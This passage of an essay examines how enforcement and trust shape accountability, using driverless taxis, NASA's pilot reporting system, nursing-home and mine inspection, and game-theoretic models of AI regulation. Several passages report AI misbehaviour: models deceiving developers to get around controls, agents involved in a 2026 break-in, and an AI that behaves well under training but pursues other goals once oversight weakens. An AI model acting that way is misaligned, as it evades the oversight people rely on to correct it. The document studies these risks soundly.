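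The taxi firm could film its safety drivers throughout every shift and use software to alert a manager whenever a driver looks away from the road for too long. Looking at the road is like the minimum in Falk and Kosfeld's game, and good drivers do more. They might mention that the car hesitates near cyclists, or admit that they almost missed a red light. A driver who feels spied on may keep looking at the road but stop volunteering this kind of information.

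The firm should probably install the cameras anyway. In the game, a generous agent's points can make up for a selfish agent's, but one driver's helpful comments cannot undo a death that another caused while looking at a phone, so preventing the worst behaviour matters more in this job than raising the average. Bruno Frey, who co-wrote *More Order with Less Law*, has also suggested that control does less harm where people hardly know each other. A remote operator who has never met her manager may take a camera less personally than a driver in a small team would.

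A camera whose recordings managers seldom watch is harder to defend. Before the fatal crash in Tempe in 2018, Uber's managers could review recordings of their drivers but rarely did, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board. Such a camera may reassure managers enough that they hire less carefully, but not deter drivers from using their phones. This would resemble medium enforcement in the contract game, though the crash is not evidence that it happened at Uber.

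Months of perfect attention on camera would not show how drivers behave unobserved, which should worry a manager who wants to save money by switching the cameras off. A pedestrian can rely on a driver without knowing her character as long as the cameras are running and somebody acts on the alerts.

### Reporting only what the rule demands

Suppose a new rule requires taxi firms to report every collision. One firm does so but reports nothing else, including the several near misses a month that its engineers discuss among themselves.

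The rule may have caused this silence. Before it, an engineer worried about a near miss might have called someone at the regulator. Afterwards, reporting passed to the legal department, which works to satisfy the rule's wording, as hospitals did with the waiting-list targets O'Neill criticises. But the firm may never have volunteered anything, or it may fear that frank reports will make it look more dangerous than its rivals. Its silence would be evidence that enforcement drove out goodwill only if it reported near misses before the rule and stopped afterwards, while similar firms in cities without the rule kept reporting.

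The regulator can still learn something about the firm's character, because the rule lets the firm decide whether to report near misses. A firm that reports them when it doesn't have to is probably more candid than one that doesn't. Extending the rule to near misses would remove this clue but provide more information about the cars. In the earlier example, where half the firms are candid, the regulator hears about 60 of every 100 near misses without a rule and all 100 with a perfectly enforced one. A regulator whose main concern is fixing dangerous junctions should prefer the 100 reports, even if they make it harder to tell which firms to trust.

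Rules are seldom perfectly enforced, especially for near misses, which may leave no damage and no witnesses. A partly enforced rule could be worse for trust than full enforcement or none. Passengers would assume somebody was checking and choose the cheapest taxi, and a firm that spent money on honest reporting would lose business to one that hid its mistakes.

### When enforcement displaces trust and when it supports it

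The effect of rules on trust seems to depend on who makes them. *Trust and the Law* (2022), a survey, finds that rules imposed by an experimenter or by one powerful player tend to weaken people's motives to trust, while rules that people adopt by referendum tend to increase cooperation. In a variant of Falk and Kosfeld's game where players could first make informal agreements, the hidden cost of control also disappeared when the minimum bound both players. The taxi firm could therefore let drivers vote on who sees the camera footage, and record managers' decisions about shift lengths. Neither step would make the cameras less effective at catching a driver using a phone.

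Enforcement is more likely to displace trust when it dictates how people do work they already want to do well. It is more likely to support trust when it makes powerful parties keep their promises or produces records that help people find trustworthy partners. The strength of enforcement also matters. Very strong enforcement can make trust unnecessary for the conduct it covers, so more enforcement is not always worse. The main danger is enforcement that makes people feel protected without deterring those who would harm them.

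If the enforcement is permanent, it may not matter much that it hides people's motives. But many cities will want to relax their rules once driverless taxis have a good record, and a record built entirely under compulsion is poor evidence of how firms will behave afterwards. Such a city could require collision reports, let firms decide whether to report some less serious events, and relax the rules first for firms that report those events anyway. In the meantime, it would hear about fewer of the less serious events. Firms might also start reporting them only to win lighter rules, so the city would have to keep the reward small or keep checking after relaxing the rules.

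## The argument that accountability depends on trust

A city that leaves some reports voluntary relies on taxi firms to tell it things it could not easily find out itself. Regulators are often in this position, even when they have strong legal powers. No regulator was watching when the taxi nearly hit the pedestrian. The remote operator knows how briefly she looked at the suggested path, her manager knows how many cars she had to watch, and the pedestrian knows how close the car came. A forum can question all of them, but only after it learns about the near miss.

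The operator, her manager and the pedestrian may each keep quiet. The operator is likely to admit that she only glanced at the screen if she expects fair treatment for an honest mistake. Her manager will hand over the staffing figures more readily if he doesn't expect the regulator to twist them. The pedestrian won't bother to complain unless somebody seems likely to listen. On the rival view, a forum therefore gets too little information without trust, however strong its powers are.

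This argument mostly concerns trust in the forum, which is much narrower than public trust in the machine. Taxi staff could be frank with the regulator even if the city's residents hate the taxis. Public trust matters mainly because it affects whether people complain. Suppose taxis frighten 100 pedestrians a month in each of two districts. Thirty complain in the first district, where residents expect to be heard, but only five complain in the second, where they don't. A regulator that sends inspectors wherever complaints are most common will neglect the second district, which will confirm its residents' low opinion of the regulator.

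### How much trust candour requires

Suppose an engineer makes a mistake that carries a penalty F, and that if she says nothing, the chance of anyone discovering it is q. The regulator promises not to penalise people who report their own mistakes, and she thinks it will keep this promise with probability t. Silence costs her qF on average and reporting costs (1 − t)F, so reporting is cheaper when

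t > 1 − q.

If the chance of discovery is 5%, she has to be more than 95% confident in the promise. If it is 40%, she only has to be more than 60% confident.

She may also care about safety for its own sake. If she would accept a tenth of the penalty to help prevent an accident, then at a 5% chance of discovery she needs only 85% confidence. If the regulator doubles the penalty, the amount she would accept is only a twentieth of the new penalty, and she needs 90%. Harsher penalties can therefore make people less candid even if they think the regulator is just as honest as before.

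### Selection and sanctions

The political scientist Jane Mansbridge has argued that people who demand more accountability usually have only one kind in mind. In the *sanctions model*, voters assume that a politician's interests conflict with theirs, so they watch her and threaten to remove her. In the *selection model*, voters choose a politician who already shares their aims and then mostly leave her alone. She still accounts for her decisions, either by explaining them to voters or by discussing them with voters in a two-way exchange. *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins* (Mansbridge, 2005) calls these narrative and deliberative accountability, and punishment plays little part in either.

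Selection works only if the representative shares the voters' aims and the voters have good information about her motives or past conduct. *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (2008) adds that selection is efficient when the representative will face unpredictable decisions, is hard to monitor and has to act flexibly. In a 2010 lecture called *Against Accountability*, Mansbridge argued that the right balance between selection and sanctions depends on corruption. The more corrupt a regime is, the more its citizens need sanctions, while in a cleaner one they can rely mainly on selection and use sanctions as a supplement.

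Like the critics of enforcement in the previous section, she thinks tight control makes motivated people work less well. She cites an experiment by Edward Deci (1971) in which people who had been paid to solve puzzles solved fewer once the pay stopped than people who had never been paid. She also thinks openness has drawbacks. Record-keeping takes time, which O'Neill also complains about, and negotiators tend to posture when they speak in public. She proposes publishing the facts and the reasons for a decision but letting people deliberate in private, as the US Supreme Court does.

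Mansbridge was writing about politicians and officials, but granting a taxi permit is also a kind of selection. A regulator cannot foresee every set of roadworks or watch every remote operator, so it has good reason to choose firms carefully. It is more doubtful that a firm shares the public's aims, because it earns money from each mile its cars drive. Mansbridge's model probably fits individual safety engineers better than their employers.

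The selection model also needs more accountability than it first appears to. Voters or regulators can choose an honest candidate only if they can verify the candidate's reputation, usually from records that somebody had to keep and answer for. Much of the trust that allows for less checking after selection therefore comes from checking done before it.

### What pilots tell NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

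The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. It received no reports in its first six months, according to AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview with Linda Connell, who later ran its replacement. The pilots' union told the FAA that the reports could not go to the FAA itself. The FAA apparently came to agree, since *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* describes it as recognising that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. In April 1976 the FAA handed the job to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. The FAA still pays for the programme, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and NASA runs it.

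The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, and has received over 2.3 million in all. The reports come from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else who sees something unsafe.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what reporters get in return. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if:

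- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that she is unfit to fly;
- the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years; and
- she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it.

Two analysts read each report and may phone the reporter to clarify it. They then return the strip of the form that carries her name, which serves as proof that she reported, and destroy the original. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, but it has sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that can. In one case, pilots reported blinding light from the mirrors of a solar power plant in the California desert. NASA issued an alert, and the mirrors were eventually repositioned.

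The jump from no reports to hundreds a month is striking evidence that people care who receives their reports, but it doesn't isolate the effect of trust, because the FAA's deputy administrator also insisted on strong protection from penalties. A pilot might file a report only to protect her licence. But Connell said that about 42% of reports didn't involve broken rules, so many reporters had no penalty to avoid.

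ASRS is also not accountability in Bovens' sense, because NASA neither judges the pilot nor imposes consequences, and soon it no longer knows who she is. The system shows that safety information can depend on trust. It helps accountability only indirectly, for example when an alert prompts questions about an airport's confusing signs. The system needed pilots to trust NASA, not the FAA. Connell credits their trust partly to legislation that named NASA as the recipient of reports. That rule bound the more powerful party, like the binding wage promises in the experiment by Bartling and colleagues.

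### Just culture and where to draw the line

Safety specialists call the principle behind the FAA's waiver *just culture*. People should be able to report honest mistakes without punishment, but should still answer for reckless or deliberate acts. The psychologist James Reason popularised the idea in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), where he argued that whether staff report near misses depends on how their organisation handles blame.

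Sidney Dekker (2007), a safety researcher and pilot, objected in *Just Culture* that somebody has to draw the line between honest and culpable mistakes. Staff will care a great deal whether that person is a colleague who knows the job or a prosecutor who does not. An ordinary lapse can also look like negligence after a disaster.

The waiver avoids some of this trouble by using fairly clear tests, but it excludes accidents. Two pilots who make the same inadvertent mistake are therefore treated differently if only one of them has an accident. That may be a reasonable compromise, since the public would be unlikely to accept a system that guaranteed leniency after a fatal crash. But it means that pilots have the least protection for speaking candidly after an accident, which is when investigators most need them to do so.

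Critics from the other side also object that "honest mistake" can become an excuse for people with power. A pilot who misreads a chart shares the danger with her passengers, but a manager who gives each remote operator too many cars to watch is not in danger and may have chosen the number deliberately. Under just culture, that manager has a weaker claim to protection than the operator.

### Trust in nursing homes

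ASRS separates the people who receive reports from the people who punish. In most regulation the same inspector does both jobs, so Australian nursing homes are a closer test of the argument. In *Trust and Compliance* (1994), Braithwaite and Makkai asked whether homes improve when inspectors treat their managers as trustworthy. According to Murphy's *The role of trust in nurturing compliance* (2004), inspectors rated 410 homes against 31 standards and rated them again about 18 months later. The researchers also interviewed each home's director. Homes were more likely to improve if their managers felt that the inspectors had treated them with trust the first time.

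Inspectors may have trusted some homes because they were well managed. They treated homes that seemed likely to slip into poor care with more distrust, so they may simply have been good at guessing which homes would improve. Looking at the change between two inspections helps, because a home that was good all along doesn't count as improved. But a manager who fully intends to fix a problem may both win the inspector's trust and fix the problem. Only an experiment that told some inspectors, chosen at random, to begin with trust could rule out this explanation.

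Other studies of the same 410 homes suggest how trust might work. In *Why openness with health inspectors pays*, Rickwood and Braithwaite found that good homes tended to be open with inspectors and poor ones were not, and that the free flow of information helped inspectors improve care. This is the closest the nursing home research comes to the claim that accountability depends on information people choose to give.

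*Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (Braithwaite, 1994) compared styles of nursing home inspection. Compliance improved significantly after visits by teams that believed in disapproving of failures while still respecting the people responsible, and it fell after visits by teams that stigmatised them. Tolerant and understanding teams came in between, so leniency does not seem to explain the improvement. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (Braithwaite and Makkai) found some evidence that homes complied more if their chief executives thought inspectors would detect violations, but none that the likelihood or severity of punishment mattered. The available punishments covered a narrow range, so this may not hold for a regulator that can close a business.

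Trust may also matter after a verdict, when people decide whether to accept it. In 1998 the Australian Taxation Office told about 42,000 investors in tax-avoidance schemes that they had to repay their deductions, with interest and penalties. More than three years later, over half still had not agreed to settle. Many said their accountants had sold them the schemes as legal. Murphy surveyed 2,292 of the investors and concluded that people who think an authority treats them fairly are more willing to trust its motives and accept its decisions. However, people facing a large bill may call the authority unfair however it treats them, so the debt may have caused some of the distrust.

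### Mines before and after a disaster

The most serious objection to relying on trust is that it leads to *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. The coal mines of New South Wales, where inspectors moved from one extreme to the other, provide evidence for both this objection and the argument that accountability depends on trust.

For decades the state's mines inspectorate preferred to advise and persuade. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Regulation and the Role of Trust*, report that 33 people died in the state's coal mines in the seven years before 1996 and that the inspectorate prosecuted nobody over the deaths. Gunningham had found in an earlier study that inspectors, who had excellent relations with companies, routinely told the managers of an asbestos mine when they were coming, which gave the managers time to hide many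 of the worst violations.

In 1996 four miners at the Gretley colliery broke through into old, flooded workings and drowned. After an inquiry and pressure from the miners' union, the government set up an investigations unit staffed mostly by former police officers. By August 2008 the state had won 33 prosecutions under its 1999 enforcement policy. Some were against individual managers, and many in the industry thought these managers had done nothing blameworthy. In the Gretley case, for example, the mine had relied on inaccurate plans from a government department, but the judge held that the defendants should have checked the plans themselves.

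Gunningham and Sinclair interviewed 151 people at 13 mines, as well as company executives, inspectors and union officials. Managers and inspectors agreed that information had stopped flowing freely. One inspector said that managers refused to talk without a lawyer 10% to 20% of the time. Another could still piece together what had happened, but it took longer and sometimes he missed the root cause. A mining company complained that prosecutions delayed the lessons of fatal accidents by more than two years. Many inspectors had also stopped giving safety advice in case a company used it as a defence in court.

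This is good evidence that fear of prosecution reduces candour. Managers have an interest in saying so, and the coal industry's research programme helped to pay for the study, but inspectors had less reason to exaggerate and said much the same. Gunningham and Sinclair found no credible statistics on whether the mines became more dangerous, partly because the inspectorate had no proper database of incidents before Gretley.

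It also does not show that accountability worked better before 1996. Inspectors then had plenty of information but rarely acted on it, so the relation lacked the possibility of consequences that Bovens requires. Inspectors and managers trusted each other, but the people in danger were miners, whose union had concluded that prosecution was a "dead duck". The objection about capture therefore succeeds against the idea that regulators should simply maintain good relations with firms. Anyone arguing for trust has to specify whose trust they mean, because a forum that wins the trust of account-givers by never judging them largely stops functioning as a forum.

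A minority of inspectors still avoided both extremes. They began with advice, warned managers in advance if they were considering a serious breach, and became tough only with those who would not cooperate. People at their mines reported high levels of trust. Braithwaite and Makkai recommend the same approach, which scholars call *responsive regulation*: regulators trust first and escalate if somebody abuses that trust. Gunningham and Sinclair would also decide whether to prosecute based on how much danger a company created, its record and how culpable it was, whether or not anybody got hurt. A company that recklessly endangered miners could then face trial even if they all escaped, while a conscientious manager would have less to fear from an unlucky accident.

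Responsive regulation still depends on inspectors who can tell whether a manager is cooperating or only appears to be. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite (1992) proposed giving a third party, such as a union or a public interest group, the same information as the regulator and the power to act on it. For driverless taxis, this could be a group that represents pedestrians. Its involvement would make private deals between firms and regulators harder, though firms might be less frank in front of a critic.

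### Reporting incidents and employers in AI

Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert the authorities sooner if lives are at risk. Members of the public can report incidents too. In the EU, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

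The Californian scheme resembles ASRS in that the office receiving the reports is separate from the attorney general, who enforces the law, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. But companies must report, and doing so doesn't protect them from penalties. The Act's definition of an incident mostly covers events involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, so many near misses fall outside it. An AI company that had a narrow escape like the one before the TWA crash might have no duty to report it.

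Employees can fill part of this gap. The Act forbids developers from retaliating against staff who assess or manage these risks for reporting a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects those who report suspected violations of the law but helps less if the danger breaks no law. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act, and it protects contractors and former staff as well as employees.

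Whistleblowing only partly supports the view that accountability depends on trust. Pilots who write to NASA are often reporting their own mistakes, whereas a whistleblower is usually reporting an employer she no longer trusts to listen. Her distrust makes the company accountable. But she needs to trust the official who receives her report to protect her and act on it. Laws can punish retaliation, but they can't make her believe that anyone will act. A regulator that visibly followed up early reports would probably get more of them.

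Hugging Face reconstructed what OpenAI's agents had done in the July 2026 break-in at the company, as DeBardeleben recounts. In August, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published a "brief independent investigation" that also discussed the agents' reasoning and apparent motives. The company that runs an agent holds most of the evidence of its reasoning. METR has no legal power to demand that evidence, so an investigation like this depends on the company's cooperation and the terms it sets for access.

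Through such cooperation, the public can learn things years earlier than it otherwise would. It also carries a risk of capture, because an evaluator that wants the company to invite it back has a reason to be lenient. This incentive does not imply that METR held anything back. A public body with a right to the records would be in a stronger position because it would not need an invitation.

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Unlike METR, a court can order a company to produce documents and make its staff testify under oath. A state that never sued would also risk repeating what happened in the mines before Gretley. But lawyers for other AI companies may now advise them to show outside investigators less, which would repeat what happened in the mines after Gretley. It is too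 early to know whether this will happen.

### Whether records can replace candour

A regulator with enough legal power might not need anyone to be candid. It could require cars and AI agents to record everything, subpoena the records and inspect firms without warning. This objection is stronger for machines than for people. Investigators can read a car's log without relying on someone who could lose a licence by being candid, and they can read thousands of an agent's actions without its cooperation, provided the log is complete and nobody has altered it.

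Records are better at showing what happened than why. A flight recorder could show that the TWA crew descended to 1,800 feet, but the lesson for other pilots was that the wording of a clearance could mislead a competent crew. Airlines that monitor flight data seem to recognise this, as many of their programmes include incentives for pilots to write an explanation when the data triggers an alert, according to SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. The taxi's log would show that the operator approved the path within a second, but not that she had learned to ignore a warning that appeared on every trip.

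Firms also decide what to record, and investigators have to know what to request. For example, no regulator would have thought to subpoena pilots' opinions of a solar power plant. Even then, a firm may hand over only part of what it has, as Cruise did after one of its driverless cars injured a pedestrian in 2023.

Compulsory records are better for other purposes, such as measuring trends. SKYbrary warns against drawing statistical conclusions from the number of ASRS reports. If reports of glare double in a year, glare may have doubled, or a newsletter may have reminded pilots to report it. A city that wants to know whether driverless taxis are becoming safer needs data that firms cannot choose to withhold.

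Records and legal duties can also make people more candid. In the earlier example, the engineer compared the cost of reporting with the cost of silence. Suppose the law now doubles the penalty for anyone who conceals a mistake. Silence then costs 2qF on average, and reporting is cheaper when t > 1 − 2q. The confidence she needs in the regulator's promise of leniency becomes:

| Chance of discovery | No extra penalty for concealment | Double penalty for concealment |
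|---|---|---|
| 5% | More than 95% | More than 90% |
| 40% | More than 60% | More than 20% |
| 60% | More than 40% | None |

Where discovery is likely, as after a collision that several cameras recorded, the law can get an admission even from someone who has no trust in the regulator. The objection largely succeeds there. It is much weaker in the first row, where she would still need to be 90% sure of the promise even if the penalty were doubled. That row includes many near misses, as well as doubts that an engineer has mentioned to nobody. A regulator that wants to hear about these problems before an accident still has to persuade people that it will treat them fairly.

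## How trust and accountability affect each other over time

Trust and accountability could each cause the other, because people judge whether a regulator will treat them fairly partly by what it did with earlier reports. A regulator that receives few reports catches few firms, which gives people little reason to send more, while one that receives many can build a record that encourages others to come forward.

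### A small model of detection and reporting

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A taxi firm saves 2 by skipping safety work and pays 10 if the regulator catches it. If the chance of detection is q, skipping the work costs the firm 10q on average, so a firm that cares only about money complies when q is above 0.2. Inspectors alone provide a chance of 0.1. Witnesses, who include pedestrians and the firm's own staff, add 0.3 times s, the share of them who report what they see:

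q = 0.1 + 0.3s

The firm therefore complies only if more than a third of witnesses report.

Suppose witnesses also respond to results. After a year in which the firm complied, they conclude that the regulator works, and the share willing to report moves halfway towards 80%. After a year in which it didn't, the share moves halfway towards 10%. Two cities with the same law, fines and inspectors can then drift apart:

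| Year | City A: share reporting | City A: detection | City B: share reporting | City B: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.22 | 30% | 0.19 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.28 | 20% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.31 | 15% | 0.145 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.325 | 12.5% | 0.1375 |

Both outcomes sustain themselves. Someone who surveyed the cities in year four would find both trust and compliance in City A and neither in City B, but could not tell from the results that the cities began only ten points apart.

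City B can secure compliance by inspecting more. If inspectors alone have a 0.25 probability of detecting a violation, the firm complies even if nobody reports. After a year of inspections at that level, the share of people reporting violations would rise from 12.5% to about 46%, and the city could then return to ordinary inspections without losing compliance. Here accountability comes first and trust follows, and that trust reduces the inspections needed to keep the firm accountable.

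A publicity campaign that persuaded more than a third of witnesses to report would also work, provided the regulator acted on their reports. If the regulator ignored most of them, so that witnesses added at most 0.05 to detection, detection could never exceed 0.15. The firm would carry on as before, and people would learn that reporting made no difference.

The city could also raise the fine. If it is above 20, the inspectors' 0.1 chance of detection is enough by itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar condition to Indian data protection law, using illustrative figures. Compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, and a breach that leads to a sanction costs 3.5 billion in fines and lost reputation, so a firm should comply if the chance of such a breach is above 2.9%. When fines are this large relative to the cost of compliance, the regulator's ability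 to detect violations matters more than further increases in the fines. Harsher penalties can also lower s by making staff less candid, as in the earlier example of the engineer.

### If inspection discourages reporting

City B's escape depends on an assumption that may be false, namely that extra inspections don't put witnesses off. Suppose instead that each percentage point added to the inspectors' chance of detection lowers the share of witnesses who report by five points. Starting from City A's first year, and before any feedback from results, this gives:

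| Detection by inspectors | Share reporting | Total detection | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 40% | 0.22 | Complies |
| 0.15 | 15% | 0.195 | Skips the work |
| 0.18 | 0% | 0.18 | Skips the work |
| 0.25 | 0% | 0.25 | Complies |

Raising inspection from 0.10 to 0.15 lowers total detection, because it adds 0.05 through inspection but loses 0.075 through missing reports. Extra inspection has this effect whenever each added point reduces reporting by more than about 3.3 points (1/0.3). If each added point reduced reporting by only two points, the same increase in inspection would raise total detection to 0.24.

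Inspection above 0.2 still secures compliance, so the worst policy in this version is to increase inspection without going above that level. But a city that relies on heavy inspection can't safely reduce it unless the witnesses return.

Some of the best evidence on this trade-off comes from Secure Communities, an American programme in which local police helped federal authorities identify unauthorised immigrants. *Community Engagement and Public Safety* (Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst, 2026) finds that Hispanic victims became less likely to report crimes under the programme, and that offending against Hispanics increased. The paper calculates that a 10% fall in reporting raises offending by 7.9%. NBER's *Increased Immigration Enforcement and the Public Safety of Hispanics*, which summarises an earlier version of the research, puts the fall in reporting at 30%.

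The number of reported crimes did not change, because more crimes occurred but victims reported a smaller share of them. Report counts could mislead a taxi regulator in the same way. If near misses rose from 100 to 125 a month while the share reported fell from 40% to 32%, the regulator would still receive 40 reports a month.

In Gonçalves and colleagues' formal model, the threat of deportation deters offenders but also discourages victims from reporting crimes, so offending can rise or fall. Victims are discouraged only if they believe that they, or people close to them, are at risk. By analogy, heavier inspection would probably discourage reports from a taxi firm's engineers and operators more than from pedestrians, who have nothing to fear from an inspector. In *Gang Behavior, Law Enforcement, and Community Values*, Akerlof and Yellen also made crime depend on whether residents cooperate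 with the police. In their model, gangs hold back mainly because they fear alienating their own neighbourhoods.

### When regulators have their own interests

The regulator in the taxi model always does its job. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), Alalawi, Bova and colleagues let the regulator choose whether to do so. Their model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy others who are doing better instead of calculating the best strategy. Users decide whether to trust an AI system, which in this model means adopting it. Developers decide whether to pay for safety, and regulators decide whether to pay for enforcement.

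In their main examples, adoption is worth 4 to the developer and 4 to the regulator, which might be funded by a tax on sales. Safety costs the developer 0.5, and the penalty for being caught is 1.5. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5, plus another 0.5 if it has to punish someone. When users adopt the system, the payoffs are:

| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
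|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | Less than 4, perhaps below 0 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Does not enforce | Less than 4, perhaps below 0 | 4 | 4 |

Whatever developers do, regulators earn more by not enforcing. They therefore stop enforcing, and developers then stop paying for safety. Users adopt the unsafe system only if it is still better than nothing. Increasing the penalty makes no difference, because nobody imposes it.

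One remedy is for the government to reward regulators that catch unsafe developers, but this gives regulators a reason to enforce only while there are unsafe developers to catch. If the reward is worth 1.5 after the cost of punishing, and everyone adopts, enforcement is worthwhile only when more than a third of developers are unsafe. Developers become safer, regulators stop enforcing, developers cut corners again, and the cycle repeats. Alalawi and colleagues also write that safe development can be stable without enforcement if unsafe AI harms users. Their equations contradict this, since a developer that nobody checks saves 0.5 by cutting corners and risks nothing.

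The other remedy is *conditional trust*, where users adopt a system only if its regulator has a reputation for enforcing the rules. When developers are safe, a regulator that enforces the rules earns 3.5. A regulator that doesn't enforce them would earn 4 from users who trust unconditionally, but nothing from users who trust conditionally. Conditional trust therefore gives regulators a reason to keep enforcing the rules after developers have become safe, which breaks the cycle.

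This works only if regulation is cheap enough. If enforcement costs 5, a regulator loses money on it even when everyone adopts. Users may then be worse off for being careful, because they give up an unsafe system that would still have been of some use to them.

The model doesn't mix the two kinds of user, but its payoffs suggest that a regulator would still have reason to enforce if only some users were conditional. A regulator that doesn't enforce saves 0.5 per user but loses 4 per conditional user, so enforcing is the better choice when more than one user in eight (0.5/4) is conditional. The other users would benefit too, even though they never think about the regulator.

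In the taxi city, conditional trust protects the pedestrian only indirectly. She never rides, so she can't punish a lax regulator by refusing to, and has to hope that enough passengers are careful. The mechanism also requires a regulator that loses money when people stop using the technology, and this financial stake gives the regulator a reason to hide failures. The model excludes such concealment by assuming that reputations are accurate.

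Someone has to establish accurate reputations, so *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds journalists and other commentators as a fourth player. If commentators report accurately on developers, users can avoid unsafe systems and developers behave safely without any enforcement. But commentators have their own interests. If a commentator who doesn't investigate is wrong half the time, and an investigation costs 0.5, investigating is worthwhile when the combined reputational stakes (the gain from being right plus the loss from being wrong) are above 1. If it costs 5, the stakes have to be above 10. Investigating a driverless taxi firm's software is probably closer to the second case than reporting on a crash is.

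### Language models as players

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play the user, the developer and the regulator, with payoffs like those in the table. In each game, all three players were copies of the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large, both now well behind the best models.

In single-round games, conditional trust made GPT-4o's players more willing to adopt, comply and enforce. But Mistral's players mostly did none of these things under conditional trust, even when the cost of regulation was low and the original theory predicts a good outcome. Over ten rounds without conditional trust, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative but became less so, while cooperation among Mistral's players dipped and then recovered.

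Such disagreement is unsurprising, since *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that agents' overall rule compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending only on the model used. These games therefore show how particular language models respond to a description of a game, and are poor evidence of how people would respond to a regulator. They would be more relevant if firms began to let AI agents make compliance decisions.

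### When success reduces checking

One user in eight checking regulators' records may be enough to keep regulators enforcing the rules. But when every regulator enforces them, users who never check get the same results with less effort. The users who do check then have no incentive to continue, so successful enforcement can lead them to stop.

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) model this directly in *Trust or Check?*. They criticise earlier models, including some of their own, for treating trust as adoption, and instead define it as checking less often. This definition is an improvement, though it still captures reliance rather than an attitude. Some users in the model always adopt and never check. Others check every round and leave after a bad one. Still others check every round until they have seen three good ones in a row, then check only a quarter of the time.

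Widespread use of safe AI is stable in this model if the penalty for unsafe development exceeds the cost of safety. Unsafe development with no adoption is stable if unsafe AI does users more harm than good. Both conditions can hold at once, so the outcome can depend on the starting point, as it did in the two taxi cities.

If the penalty for being unsafe is too small to deter developers, safety depends on users' checks. In one set of simulations, being safe reduced a developer's payoff by 0.5, while the penalty reduced it by only 0.1. When checking reduced users' payoffs only slightly, developers became safe. When it reduced them by 0.5, developers alternated between safe and unsafe as users relaxed and became wary again. When it reduced them by 1, users mostly stopped checking, developers exploited this, and users then abandoned the technology.

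The cycle follows from the payoffs. If everyone adopts at first, unsafe development is unprofitable as long as more than about 11% of users check, because those users leave after one bad round out of ten. But while developers are safe, users who check do slightly worse than users who don't, so the share who check tends to shrink towards 11%.

Random checks can help. In another version, simulated users learned by trial and error. With the cost of checking set at 2, safe development collapsed when users tried a random strategy 1% of the time, but 56% of developers kept developing safely when users did so 10% of the time. A regulator could copy this by continuing to inspect a few firms at random, however good their records are.

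The developers in this model are either safe throughout or unsafe throughout. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) includes a more worrying player, who behaves well until its partner relaxes and then cheats. The paper compares this player to an AI system that appears to share its developers' goals during training but pursues different goals once oversight weakens. If the partner still checks a quarter of the time, the cheating goes undetected for about four rounds on average. If the partner checks 4% of the time, this rises to 25 rounds, provided the game lasts long enough.

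Checking less can still be the better policy. In Perret and colleagues' simulations, players who relaxed after several good rounds did well even when such cheats were present. They also overlooked some honest mistakes, whereas players who retaliated against every bad round could get stuck in mutual retaliation after one mistake. A taxi regulator that investigates every hesitation at a junction might ruin a good relationship for little gain.

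Some evidence suggests that people behave like this. Perret and colleagues cite an experiment in which investors could pay to see how a partner had behaved. They checked less often when checking cost more and in later rounds. This fits the earlier finding that operators in the pasteurisation plant seldom checked controllers they trusted. But the investors may have been right to check less often if their partners had proved honest.

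Relaxing oversight is more dangerous when problems accumulate unnoticed. Suppose a taxi firm's software acquires one new fault a month, and a monthly review has a 50% chance of finding each fault. On average, one fault will remain after each review. After a good year, the firm scales back the review, which then has only a 10% chance of finding each fault. A year later, almost seven faults will remain, and the number will keep rising towards nine. If each hidden fault has a 1% chance of causing an accident in any month, the firm still has a better than even chance of getting through that year without one. If it does, its managers would probably conclude that the old reviews had been a waste of money.

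Witnesses can become complacent too. In the taxi model, good results make people more willing to report. Suppose instead that reporting in City A, which has reached 80%, falls by ten points in every quiet year because people stop thinking about safety. After five such years, reporting will be at 30%, detection will be at 0.19, and the firm will stop complying. If the first serious accident alarms people into reporting again, the city will go through cycles of safety and neglect. If it convinces them that the regulator is useless, reporting will keep falling and City A will end up like City B.

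### What models can settle about order

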